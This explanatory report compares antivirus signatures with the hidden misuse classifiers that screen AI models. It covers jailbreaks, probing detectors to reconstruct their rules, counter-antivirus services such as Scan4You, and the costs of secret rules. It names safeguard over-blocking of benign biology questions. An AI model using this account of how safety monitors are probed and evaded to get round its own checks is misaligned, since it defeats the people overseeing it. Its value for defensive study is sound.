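# Antivirus signatures and secret misuse classifiers in AI systems: does hidden detection decay as attackers probe it?

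## Signatures, misuse classifiers and what "decay" means

Antivirus software looks for malware, which is software written to do harm, such as viruses, worms and password stealers. Antivirus companies study a malicious program, write a rule that recognises it and keep the rule secret. Malware authors then change the program until the rule no longer fits, and the companies write another. Firms that run large AI models similarly use automatic detectors, parts of which they hide, to keep their systems from helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. These detectors sit between the user and the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors on requests and answers as standard for the most capable models. Whether they decay as antivirus rules do depends first on what each kind of detector is and what "decay" means.

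### From an input to a verdict

The basic antivirus rule is the signature, a stored pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, whose presence marks a file as known malware. Park's *Cooperative heuristics* illustrates this with a harmless text, "apple, banana, orange in a basket", in place of malware. An analyst might choose "ana, orange in a baske" as the signature, and the scanner then searches every file for that exact text. An innocent file almost never matches. But the signature also fails to match if the basket becomes a yellow basket or the banana is listed first, though the fruit is the same. A variant is a changed copy of this sort, which does the same thing as the original but may no longer match its signature. Under strict matching, a human analyst has to write a new signature for each variant the scanner misses.

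Park, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, proposed a looser scheme. "Apple", "banana" and "orange" each carry a weight of 0.25, and "basket" carries 0.5. The scanner adds up the weights of whatever it finds and raises an alarm if the total is 1 or more. The yellow basket now scores 1.25, so the scanner catches it. "Orange in a basket" scores 0.75 and passes. "Basket, basket, basket in a basket" scores 2 and raises an alarm, which is silly, but a flexible scheme will produce some silly matches. An ordinary signature is a single pattern with a weight of 1 in this scheme.

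A misuse classifier uses a trained model instead of a word list. It reads requests to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and judges whether they are harmful. For example, when someone pastes in a blood test and asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 what a raised value means, a smaller AI system checks the exchange for dangerous biology. If it judges the exchange safe, Fable 5 answers. If not, a less capable model answers instead. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the threshold so cautiously that almost every biology question went to the less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests, with some of the main improvements in questions about lab results and symptoms.

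Developers train the classifier on examples rather than writing its rule down as an analyst writes down a string, so the rule is spread across the model's parameters. From the outside, the two detectors look much alike, since each computes a score for an input and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict.

A classifier can score messages correctly and still miss harmful ones because its threshold is wrong. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, using 2,332 invented messages. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score perfectly separated harmful messages from harmless ones. Yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages, all of which a better threshold would have caught.

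A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards should prevent. It evades a misuse classifier much as a malware variant evades a signature. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places those that unlock only probably harmless requests at the mild end. At the other end is the universal jailbreak, which works for most harmful questions in a domain.

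The analogy is imperfect because a jailbreak often makes the model worse at the task, while a malware variant still does everything the original did. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreak techniques. The difference between the two techniques worried them because it suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that degrade the model less.

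### Two ways to be wrong

A detector's miss rate (the false negative rate) is the share of harmful items it fails to flag. Its false alarm rate (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other, as Park's test shows. Park ran a scanner that combined the weighted words with two other loose methods on 714 malicious files and 5,700 clean ones. The scanner labelled anything it noticed "certain", "suspicious" or "guess", and the error rates depend on which labels count as an alarm.

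| What counts as an alarm | Malware missed | Miss rate | Clean files flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain" only | 117 | 16.4% | 0 | 0% |
| "Certain" or "suspicious" | 22 | 3.1% | 9 | 0.16% |
| Any label | 7 | 1.0% | 94 | 1.6% |

The bottom row has one-sixteenth as many misses as the top row, with a false alarm rate under 2%. That trade-off looks favorable because malware made up a ninth of the test files. Harmful items are far rarer in ordinary use, so the same error rates would produce many more false alarms for each harmful item caught.

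Suppose an AI provider handles a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That rate is realistic: Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Out of 999,990 harmless requests, the classifier flags about 1,000. Even if it also catches all ten harmful ones, roughly 99 flags in every 100 are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

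share of flags that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *p* at one in 100,000, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. If the provider loosens the threshold until *f* reaches 1%, it gets 10,000 false alarms and still at most ten real catches. For even half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%.

This is an old problem in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considers a network that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson thought people would then ignore them. Message screening has the same problem even when harm is much more common. If one message in a hundred were harmful, only 8% to 20% of flags would be correct, depending on the type of harm, based on the cautious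 end of Tuzhykov's estimates for English text.

A provider can reduce the work for its staff by letting the classifier block requests automatically. The thousand false alarms then mean that a thousand people with reasonable questions get a refusal or a weaker answer. The number a company will tolerate varies. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and that its predecessor's 0.38% refusal rate had limited its practical use. For Fable 5 at launch, Anthropic gave only an upper limit, saying that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The company had deliberately included what it calls a safety margin, which means blocking some requests that are probably benign. A defender can therefore flag more, at least for a while and on a few topics. But Anthropic was already shrinking the biology margin two months later, and a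 defender who lowers the threshold after every new miss soon reaches the limit of the false alarms it can tolerate.

### What a provider can hide

A detector can be "secret" in several ways. The provider might conceal that it exists at all. More often, the provider discloses the detector but hides its rule, meaning the stored pattern or the trained model. This report uses "opacity" to mean the policy of not revealing a classifier's rule to the people it screens. The training data may be secret too, though Park mentions that many antivirus companies trade their malware collections. The threshold may be secret, or the customer may choose it, as Park suggests for banks and government offices that want stricter scanning than home users do. The provider may also hide the verdict on a given input, so that users don't learn the detector flagged it.

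A company can disclose that a detector exists but keep its verdicts secret, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5, lists the topics its new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of frontier AI. For frontier AI development, the original text, which the blogger Willison (2026) excerpted, added that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would just become less helpful.

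AI researchers objected loudly, and within two days of the release Anthropic apologised and promised to show users every flag (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Willison reproduced the company's explanation for the secrecy: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Probing means submitting inputs to a detector and learning about its hidden rule from the verdicts. Anthropic had not yet had time to build that robustness, so it hid the verdicts, hoping to ship sooner with a narrower classifier and very few false alarms.

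### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have distrusted that kind of substitution for over a century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second requires that an enemy can steal the system without causing trouble (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a key is public, and that users should be able to change the key easily. The mathematician Claude Shannon put the same idea more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system".

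*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It generally allows a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an adversary who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Unlike a good cipher key, which satisfies both conditions, a detection rule does badly on each.

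Detection rules are harder to replace than cryptographic keys. A new key is a random number that can be generated instantly and is as good as the last one. A new antivirus signature takes an analyst's time, and Anthropic's revised biology classifier took several weeks of rewriting its written rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. A detection rule also can't be picked at random, because it has to catch the same malware or dangerous questions as the old one. An attacker who has learned the old rule therefore already knows a good deal about the new one.

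Extraction is the harder problem because a detector is only useful if it acts on its verdicts. The sender learns something about the rule from every request, whether it is blocked or allowed. A patient person could work out most of Park's word list by submitting enough sentences about fruit. Hiding the verdict slows this down, though a user who gets a strangely poor answer may still guess the reason.

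Secrecy still has some value. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about what a designer should rely on, so Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test defences against an attacker who knows everything. Real attackers usually know less and need time to find out more, and how much time they need has to be measured.

### Drift, adaptive evasion and lapses

People say that a detector has "decayed" when it misses more than it used to. That can happen for quite different reasons.

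Drift is change over time in the inputs a detector receives, whether or not anyone is trying to evade it. Programmers adopt new tools and users pick up new slang, so a detector trained on last year's material receives inputs unlike any in its training data. Tuzhykov's test shows a small example of the effect across sources instead of time. The service caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude and 89.5% of those from Google's Gemini, but only 19 of 28 from Alibaba's Qwen, though nobody had asked Qwen to evade detection. With only 28 messages, the true rate for Qwen could be anywhere from about half to four fifths, so the result is better evidence that the rate is lower than of how much lower it is.

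Adaptive evasion means changing harmful inputs in response to a particular detector. An attacker notices that the detector has blocked an input and keeps altering it until it gets through. The detector may then fail completely against this attacker, and against anyone they share the method with, while performing as well as ever on everyone else's inputs.

A lapse in operation is a miss that happens because the detector is not running, however good its rule is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large lapse that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the company's biological-weapons classifiers, along with the logging, on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic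 later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the miss rate on that traffic had in effect been 100%. Testing the classifier itself would not have revealed the problem.

Most published measurements capture drift. Researchers usually train a detector, leave it unchanged (a fixed detector) and run it on inputs from later and later dates. The people behind those inputs may well have been evading some detector, but rarely the researchers' own, which they had no chance to probe. The worry about hidden detectors is mainly about adaptive evasion, and drift measurements are weak evidence about it. A detector can lose little accuracy over years of ordinary inputs and still be beaten within a week by one person who sets out to evade it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who have not adapted to the defence to be "of very limited utility".

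Commercial detectors are also hard to measure from outside because they change often. The service that Tuzhykov tested had new releases almost daily during the study. Even a single release, run three times on the same messages, changed its decision on 3.2% of them. If an outsider finds a few more misses than last month, the cause may therefore be decay, a new version or noise.

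## The antivirus cycle, from a new sample to a worn-out signature

Antivirus products are updated even more often than a message-screening service with near-daily releases. By the late 2000s, malware kept arriving that the old signatures didn't match, so Symantec was sending out new ones several dozen times a day, according to Griffin, Schneider and colleagues in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*. Every signature goes through much the same cycle, and at each step the vendor and the malware author know different things.

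### A sample reaches the vendor

The cycle starts when a suspicious file arrives at the antivirus company. Symantec got its files from customers and competitors. In 1995 people were writing a little over three new viruses a day, and human analysts could only just keep up (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1995, *Biologically inspired defenses against computer viruses*). In 2008 Symantec alone saw more than a million distinct malware samples, more than in all previous years combined. That is about 2,700 a day. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, since a single virus can turn up as many distinct files, but a vendor that writes a signature for each file has more work as the number of files grows.

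At this point the malware author knows far more than the vendor, including what the program does, how long it has been in use and what the next version will look like. The vendor has only one file, and if a customer sent it in, the malware has already reached at least one computer.

### Choosing a pattern

The analyst wants a pattern that every copy of the malware contains and no clean program does. *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, Kephart's IBM patent from the 1990s, describes how experts found such patterns by hand. They translated the machine code into readable instructions, set aside the parts likely to differ from copy to copy, and picked a stretch that seemed unlikely to occur in ordinary software. How good the signature was depended on the expert's sense of what ordinary software looks like.

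In 1994 Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold of IBM published a way to extract virus signatures automatically. According to the patent, the virus is first allowed to infect decoy programs on an isolated machine, to produce more copies. The method compares the copies to find the bytes that stay the same, then keeps only the machine instructions, because data such as text and numbers changes more readily. Every run of a chosen length in the remaining code, usually 12 to 36 bytes, is a candidate signature. A thousand bytes of stable code contain 977 candidates of 24 bytes, far more than a person would consider.

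Next, the program estimates how likely each candidate is to appear in clean software. It searches a collection of clean programs for much shorter sequences, which occur often enough to count, and extrapolates from their frequencies to the longer candidates. Searching for the candidates themselves would not be enough, because one that is missing from the collection may still appear in a clean program nobody collected.

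Griffin and colleagues based a later Symantec system, Hancock, loosely on this work, and they give the arithmetic. For a sequence of *n* bytes,

probability of the sequence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that byte *i* follows the four bytes before it. Suppose "abcd" occurs 100 times in the clean software and "e" comes next in 20 of those cases. The raw estimate for "e" is then 20%. Many four-byte contexts are rare, though, so Hancock mixes this estimate with the one for "e" after "bcd", which rests on more data. The shorter context gets a weight of √32 / (√32 + √*c*), where *c* is the number of times the longer one occurred. With *c* at 100 that is 36%. With *c* at 3,200 it would be only 9%.

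Multiplying all these chances gives very small numbers. Griffin and colleagues trained the model on a gigabyte of clean software and scored 24-byte sequences taken from malware. A cutoff around 10⁻⁴⁰ rejected 99% of the sequences that did occur in clean files and kept almost half of the good ones. A sequence reaches that cutoff if each byte has, on average, a 1-in-46 chance of following the ones before it. Similarly, when Kephart and Arnold tested IBM's model on signatures that people had written, the threshold that let no bad ones through also rejected 48% of the good ones. Rejecting a good signature does little harm, because the program can usually take another candidate from the same file.

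The method worked less well at Symantec, which acquired it from IBM in the mid-1990s and found that it produced many false alarms. Symantec's engineers thought this was because IBM's customers were mainly companies, whose software IBM could collect fairly completely, while Symantec's home users ran all kinds of programs. Hancock therefore added further checks. For example, it treats a pattern as less reliable if it appears in many unrelated malware families, since the pattern probably belongs to a standard code library that clean programs also use.

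### Testing and shipping

Symantec required its signatures to have a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and it regularly tested them against several terabytes of clean programs. When an analyst wrote a signature by hand, the test meant scanning a clean collection with the full antivirus engine, which took several hours. If the signature failed, the analyst corrected it and the scan started again. Griffin and colleagues built an index that could check 100 byte sequences a second against 32 gigabytes of clean files, and a Symantec product team was adopting it at the time. Updates went out several dozen times a day, so a finished signature would typically wait less than an hour before going out to hundreds of millions of users.

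The total delay is harder to measure, but a public collection of signatures gives some idea. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, studied nearly nine years of signatures for Snort, a program that scans network traffic instead of files. They matched 176 publicly catalogued software flaws to the signatures that detect attacks on them. Many signatures appeared on the day the flaw was disclosed, and some earlier, but a significant share took two weeks or more. Attackers exploit such gaps. Katz and Livshits cite research by Bilge and colleagues in which the volume of attacks grew by five orders of magnitude after a flaw became public. Snort's signatures are public and describe attacks on flaws, so they are only a rough guide to how fast an antivirus company responds to a new malware file.

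IBM hoped to shorten this wait by automating almost all of the work. Another of its patents, by Arnold, Chess and colleagues, describes a system that detects a virus, extracts a signature, adds it to the database and immediately starts scanning for it, calling in an expert only for hard cases. Kephart and colleagues reported that such a "computer immune system" was still a prototype in 1995. Even a perfect version would have shortened only the vendor's half of the cycle.

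### From detection to the next variant

A malware author doesn't know that a signature is coming until the update ships. After that, the author can find out as quickly as any customer by installing the product and scanning the file. An alarm shows that this version is no longer safe to use, and a second scan shows whether a changed version gets through. The alarm doesn't reveal which bytes matched, but the author can test changes without knowing. Some attackers go further and reconstruct the pattern itself. In *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis*, Filiol (2006) found that most of the commercial scanners he tested failed to prevent this. Filiol adds that most variants come from copycats who rework somebody else's malware, so the person who defeats a signature may have had nothing to do with the original.

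New variants take little effort to make. Park observed in 2006 that malware increasingly came from construction kits and shared source code, so a new file could be mostly an old program. Many signatures were also weaker than they needed to be. Griffin and colleagues write that malware authors could generally evade hand-made signatures without much trouble, because analysts tended to pick incidental text, such as an author's name, over working code. They add that analysts were so short of time that the quality of their work suffered.

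The vendor may not notice that a signature has stopped working. Users complain about false alarms. In April 2016, for example, a user reported that a Snort signature kept flagging ordinary email traffic, and the maintainers corrected it within two days. When a signature misses malware, there is no false alarm to complain about, and the vendor just sees fewer alarms for that malware family. It would also see fewer if the criminals had moved on to something else. The vendor learns which happened when somebody sends in the new variant, which restarts the cycle.

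The old signature usually stays in the product. Katz and Livshits counted far more additions than removals in the Snort collection. They explain that vendors hesitate to remove a signature because an attack that nobody sees any more may be obsolete, or attackers may have given it up because of the signature. Removing the signature is harmless if the attack is obsolete, but otherwise it invites the attack back. However, scanning time in their tests rose roughly in line with the number of signatures, both for Snort and for ClamAV, a free antivirus scanner. They also simulated a system that turns signatures down when the matching attacks fade and back up when they return. It cut false alarms by about 20% but missed a moderate number of attacks.

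A large set of signatures can also detect little malware. Katz and Livshits repeat a claim by SaneSecurity, which supplies its own signatures for ClamAV, about detection rates in August 2016. By its count, its set of just over 4,000 signatures caught 97.11% of malware, while ClamAV's standard set of almost 250,000 caught 13.82%. SaneSecurity was advertising its own product, and the result would depend heavily on which files it counted. Still, if the claim is roughly right, most of ClamAV's signatures were for files that hardly anyone was sending.

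### Why vendors moved beyond exact signatures

By 2009 most signatures in use were hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a whole file, and it typically matches only that file. Hashes almost never cause false alarms, but a vendor needs about as many of them as there are malware files. Symantec had to send all its users a signature set that had reached tens of megabytes and was growing exponentially.

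Self-changing malware had cast doubt on exact matching much earlier. Some viruses altered their own code as they spread, so two copies of the same virus might not share a signature. Malware could now produce variants without a person's help, so an analyst who wrote one signature per variant could never finish. To address this, Kephart's patent describes a method that accepts near matches as well as exact ones and lets the user choose how much mismatch to tolerate.

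Generic patterns also let one signature cover many variants. Hancock looks for 48-byte stretches of code shared by as many files in a malware family as possible. One such pattern can replace a long list of hashes and may match variants that don't exist yet. Shorter patterns would cover more files, but Griffin and colleagues found that they also raised the false alarm rate, and settled on 48 bytes as a compromise.

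Other methods pay less attention to what a file looks like and more to what it does. Park's scanner, for example, used text inside a file to infer the program's abilities, then looked for suspicious combinations. A legitimate program may start whenever the computer starts, send email, or contain a bank's web address, but a program that does all three is probably stealing banking passwords. Behaviour monitoring watches the program while it runs, so a variant that looks new but acts the same remains recognisable. However, the program has to run first. IBM had run malware to find signatures, but Griffin and colleagues decided against this because it was too slow on a large scale. On a customer's computer, monitoring may also catch malware only after it has done some damage.

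IBM's commercial antivirus product included a neural network by 1995, according to Kephart and colleagues. Such a model can flag files that match no stored pattern, but trained detectors also lose accuracy over time.

Cloud lookups moved the decision from the customer's computer to the vendor's servers. The product sends a query, such as whether a web address is known to be dangerous, and the servers return a verdict. This makes distribution easier because the vendor can update one database instead of hundreds of millions of copies. The vendor can also see the queries, which mattered a great deal for the largest service that malware authors used to test their work.

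### Private scanning services

A malware author who installs one antivirus product learns only whether that product detects the malware. The intended victims use many products, and keeping all of them installed and up to date is tedious. Public websites such as VirusTotal scan a file with many products at once, but VirusTotal stores every file it receives, as heise online's *Operation Endgame* notes. Legitimate scanning services also share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so a malware author who tests there gives the vendors a sample before the attack starts.

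Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You from 2009. The service checked files against more than 35 commercial antivirus engines and promised not to pass anything on. In the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, Diaz (2020) called anonymity its "key feature". Trend Micro, an antivirus company that followed the service for five years, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* that one scan cost $0.15, while a plan of 100,000 scans cost $30 a month, or 0.03 cents per scan. Trend Micro estimates that the business could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, equal to only 500 monthly subscriptions, and remarks that its owners could have made far more from fraud.

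According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, the developer of Citadel, a widely used malware toolkit, connected the toolkit directly to Scan4You so that users could scan their malware without visiting the website. Scan4You had at least thousands of users, according to the same document.

Such testing lets a malware author revise and retest a file in private until every important scanner misses it, rather than release it, wait for a signature and then react. The first sample the vendor sees therefore already evades its current rules. The Tech Revolutionist's *A Five-Year Journey* (2018) reproduces Trend Micro's account of one such case. In 2012, somebody at Latvian internet addresses repeatedly queried the company's web reputation system about certain web pages, minutes before criminals used those pages to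 attack people. The queries came from Scan4You, which was checking the pages for its customers.

Scan4You had kept its promise about files, but it could not check a web address against Trend Micro's cloud system without sending the company a query. Trend Micro logged these queries and began sharing evidence with the FBI in 2014. At Bondars's trial, an FBI agent conceded that he "may have" relied on information from Trend Micro. The jury convicted Bondars in May 2018, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The Fourth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in 2020.

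According to the Justice Department, one Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves later used to take about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's shops, which cost the retailer around $292 million. The department also links the service's customers to Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. Serious criminals clearly found the service worth using, but it is unclear how many of the attacks would have failed without it, since a competent group could have installed the antivirus products itself.

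It is also unclear what Scan4You's customers did after it closed. Trend Micro expected them to move to VirusCheckMate, the largest remaining competitor, but saw no considerable growth in that service's web address checks. It concluded that most of the customers had stopped using such services altogether. But Trend Micro could only count lookups that reached its own servers, so it could not have distinguished customers who had quit from those who scanned only files or had learned from the case to avoid cloud lookups.

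The market survived, and by 2025 AVCheck was one of the world's largest services for testing malware against antivirus programs, according to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut it down on 27 May of that year. They seized four domains and a server, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. Undercover investigators had bought services from the sites to confirm what they were for, and court documents allege links to known ransomware groups, which lock up victims' files and demand payment. Related sites sold "crypting", the use of software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect, so a customer could have malware crypted through one site and test it on another.

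The Dutch police also tried to undermine customers' confidence. They put up a fake AVCheck login page to confront and warn users, and said the investigation had produced key evidence about both users and administrators. Dutch police later arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running the service. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) dates the arrest to January 2026, and SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure. Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports that the wider police campaign, Operation Endgame, was still going in November 2026, when Europol and nine countries dismantled three more malware networks.

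### A hidden rule with free verdicts

Antivirus companies kept their detection patterns secret but shipped the scanner to every customer, including the attackers. Anyone with a copy could scan as many files as they liked, and when the scanner used signatures stored on the computer, they could do this without the vendor knowing. Because the patterns were secret, attackers had to work by trial and error, but testing files was so easy that this was good enough.

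Scan4You's prices also suggest that malware authors cared more about hiding their tests from antivirus vendors than about learning the vendors' rules. A public scanning site would give them verdicts for free, so the 15 cents paid for keeping the file away from the vendors. Thousands of customers used the service, and they had managed without knowing the rules. A vendor that answers from its own servers sees such tests by default and can stop answering if it objects to them.

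## What hiding a detection rule achieves, in theory

Each verdict from a scanner reveals a little about its hidden rule. Researchers first studied how much an attacker can learn this way using real antivirus products, and later using mathematical models of people trying to pass a test whose rule they may not know. Most of these models were designed with loan applicants in mind, and some of the advice drawn from them changes when the person taking the test is an attacker.

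### Recovering a pattern from verdicts

In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) used only the verdicts of three widely used commercial scanners, from Symantec, McAfee and Sophos, to try to work out their signatures, and in many cases succeeded. Just after they filled in the table of recovered signatures in their draft, the antivirus program on one of their computers quarantined the draft.

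An attacker needs fairly few scans to do this. For a malicious program of *n* instructions and a signature of *k* instructions, the number of scans grows at most in proportion to *k* log *n*. If the signature stays the same size, increasing the program from a thousand instructions to a million only doubles that limit.

Some of the signatures contained little worth keeping secret. Sophos's scanner apparently matched the entire text of three of the viruses, so there was no particular passage to discover, and any change could break the match. In the tests, it missed every altered copy of those three viruses. Shorter signatures weren't reliably better. A Symantec signature that covered only 3% of another virus missed 12% of altered copies, but one that covered 6% of its virus missed 85%.

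Filiol's *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis* found the same weakness in most of the commercial scanners it tested and proposed a different kind of pattern.

### Giving each scanner a different pattern

Filiol treats a detection pattern as a Boolean function, which takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Filiol, Jacob and Le Liard (2006), in *Evaluation methodology and theoretical model for antiviral behavioural detection strategies*, restate the model in full. For each byte that the scanner checks, a variable *X* equals 1 if the byte is in place and 0 if somebody has changed it. The function *f* combines these variables and equals 1 when the scanner raises an alarm. For an ordinary signature,

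*f* = *X*₁ AND *X*₂ AND … AND *X*ₙ

and changing a single byte is enough to turn the alarm off.

Other functions are harder to switch off. Park's weighted words, counting each word once, amount to this one:

*f* = (basket AND apple AND banana) OR (basket AND apple AND orange) OR (basket AND banana AND orange)

The four words can be present or absent in 16 combinations. This function raises an alarm on four of them, while a strict signature requiring all four words would do so on only one. A writer has to drop the basket or at least two of the fruits to avoid the alarm.

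In this model, discovering a scanner's pattern is equivalent to a standard problem in learning theory, in which someone chooses inputs, sees the outputs and tries to reconstruct the function. A well-chosen function makes this harder, but if it never changes and scans are unlimited, a patient attacker will eventually reconstruct it.

Filiol therefore suggests a probabilistic scheme, which severely limits what one attacker can learn and fails only if several attackers collude. Suppose, for example, that a vendor has twelve patterns for the same malware, and each copy of its scanner looks for three of them, chosen at random. An attacker who studies one copy can learn and remove at most three patterns. Another copy misses the altered malware only if that copy looks for the same three, which has a probability of 1 in 220. Two attackers whose copies have no patterns in common can together get past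 1 copy in 11, and four such attackers can get past every copy.

Filiol adds that the scheme could help investigators identify copycats. In the example, malware that lacks exactly three of the twelve patterns would point to the few customers whose scanners look for those three.

The security company zynamics tried to sell something similar in 2010. Dullien, Carrera and colleagues argue in *Challenging conventional wisdom on byte signatures* that the problem is attackers' ability to test against signatures as often as they like before launching an attack, not anything inherent in signatures. According to zynamics' *Challenging conventional wisdom on AV signatures (Part 2 of 2)* (2010), the company's software could usually generate dozens or even hundreds of signatures for one malware family, all matching different parts of the code. Banks would upload malware they had found to a shared server,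 and each would get a signature that no other customer saw, so a bank that leaked its signature would endanger only itself.

Much malware is packed, meaning that its real code is compressed or disguised, and a scanner has to unpack it before any signature can match. A reader pointed out that if every customer's scanner unpacks files in the same way, an attacker can concentrate on defeating that step and ignore the private signatures. Varying the signatures helps only if attackers can't evade them by defeating something all the scanners share.

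### Classification as a game

Computer scientists study the same problem more generally under the name strategic classification. A learner, such as a bank, chooses a classifier *f*. The agents, who are the people it classifies, then change their own details in order to pass. An agent who starts at *x* can move to *z* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *z*), and chooses the *z* that maximises

*f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*)

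where *f*(*z*) is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Turning a fail into a pass is therefore worth 2, and an agent moves only if the cheapest way to pass costs less than that. Agents who already pass stay where they are.

The learner wants to make as few mistakes as possible after everyone has moved. If Δ(*x*) is the place where an agent from *x* ends up and *y* is the correct verdict, the classifier's strategic risk is

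*R*(*f*) = probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) ≠ *y*

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 50 points. With a cut-off of 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more would pass, so the bank sets the cut-off at 650. People with true scores from 600 to 649 inflate them and pass, while people below 600 can't reach the cut-off. The bank makes no mistakes, but some good customers waste effort inflating their scores.

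This works because everyone knows the cut-off. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who introduced this version of the problem in 2016, assumed that agents know the classifier exactly. They thought any other assumption was unsafe, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes their warning that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", which is much like Kerckhoffs's advice about ciphers.

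### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens when a bank adopts a robust rule like this one and then keeps it secret anyway. Applicants have to guess the rule from what happened to other people, and they respond to their guess. The price of opacity is the resulting change in the bank's error rate:

price of opacity = *R*(*f*) when agents respond to their guess − *R*(*f*) when agents respond to the real rule

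A positive price means that the bank would do better to publish the rule.

A small error in guessing the cut-off can lose the bank many good customers. In the example above, suppose everyone thinks the cut-off is 645, five points too low. People with lower scores inflate them to exactly 645, and people between 645 and 649 think they are already safe. Both groups fail, so the bank loses every good customer with a true score from 600 to 649. A guess that is five points too high does much less damage. It puts off only people with true scores from 600 to 604, who wrongly think the cut-off is out of reach.

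Ghalme and colleagues found similar effects in a simulation based on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In a simpler simulation with a single cut-off, applicants' guesses about the rule were almost perfect after about 30 results, but the extra mistakes caused by secrecy levelled off at around 30% of applicants.

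These losses all fall on one side. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose verdict changes because of secrecy would have passed under an open rule and fails under the hidden one. Nobody changes in the other direction, because any move that gets an agent past the hidden rule would also have been available, and worth its cost, under the open one. So

price of opacity = share of people who are qualified and fail because of secrecy − share who are unqualified and fail because of secrecy

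Secrecy certainly increases the error rate if it changes the verdict for more than twice as many people as the open rule misjudges. Suppose the open rule misjudges 3% of people. Any unqualified person whom secrecy stops would have passed under the open rule, so they are among that 3%. If secrecy stops more than 6% of people, most of them must be qualified, and secrecy adds more errors than it removes.

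Hiding the rule can also reduce the bank's errors, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it did. Their results showing that secrecy increases errors assume the bank keeps choosing its rule as though applicants knew it. If the bank could predict how applicants would guess, it could choose a rule that accounted for their guesses. Ordinarily it can't, because hiding the rule leaves it unsure how they will respond.

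### Rules that change over time

Detection rules often change. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a learner who keeps revising its classifier as agents arrive one by one. The agents know all the past classifiers but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the past classifiers, in which each has *γ* times the weight of the next, with *γ* between 0 and 1.

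Shao and colleagues show that hiding the current classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*) or by *k*ᵢₙ, the largest number of different starting points from which agents can end up looking identical. The first factor is 10 when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when *γ* is 0.99. Each factor is unavoidable in some situations. The guaranteed limit on mistakes for their proposed learning method grows with the product of the two factors, but an alternative method can keep the number of mistakes on the order of the number of candidate classifiers.

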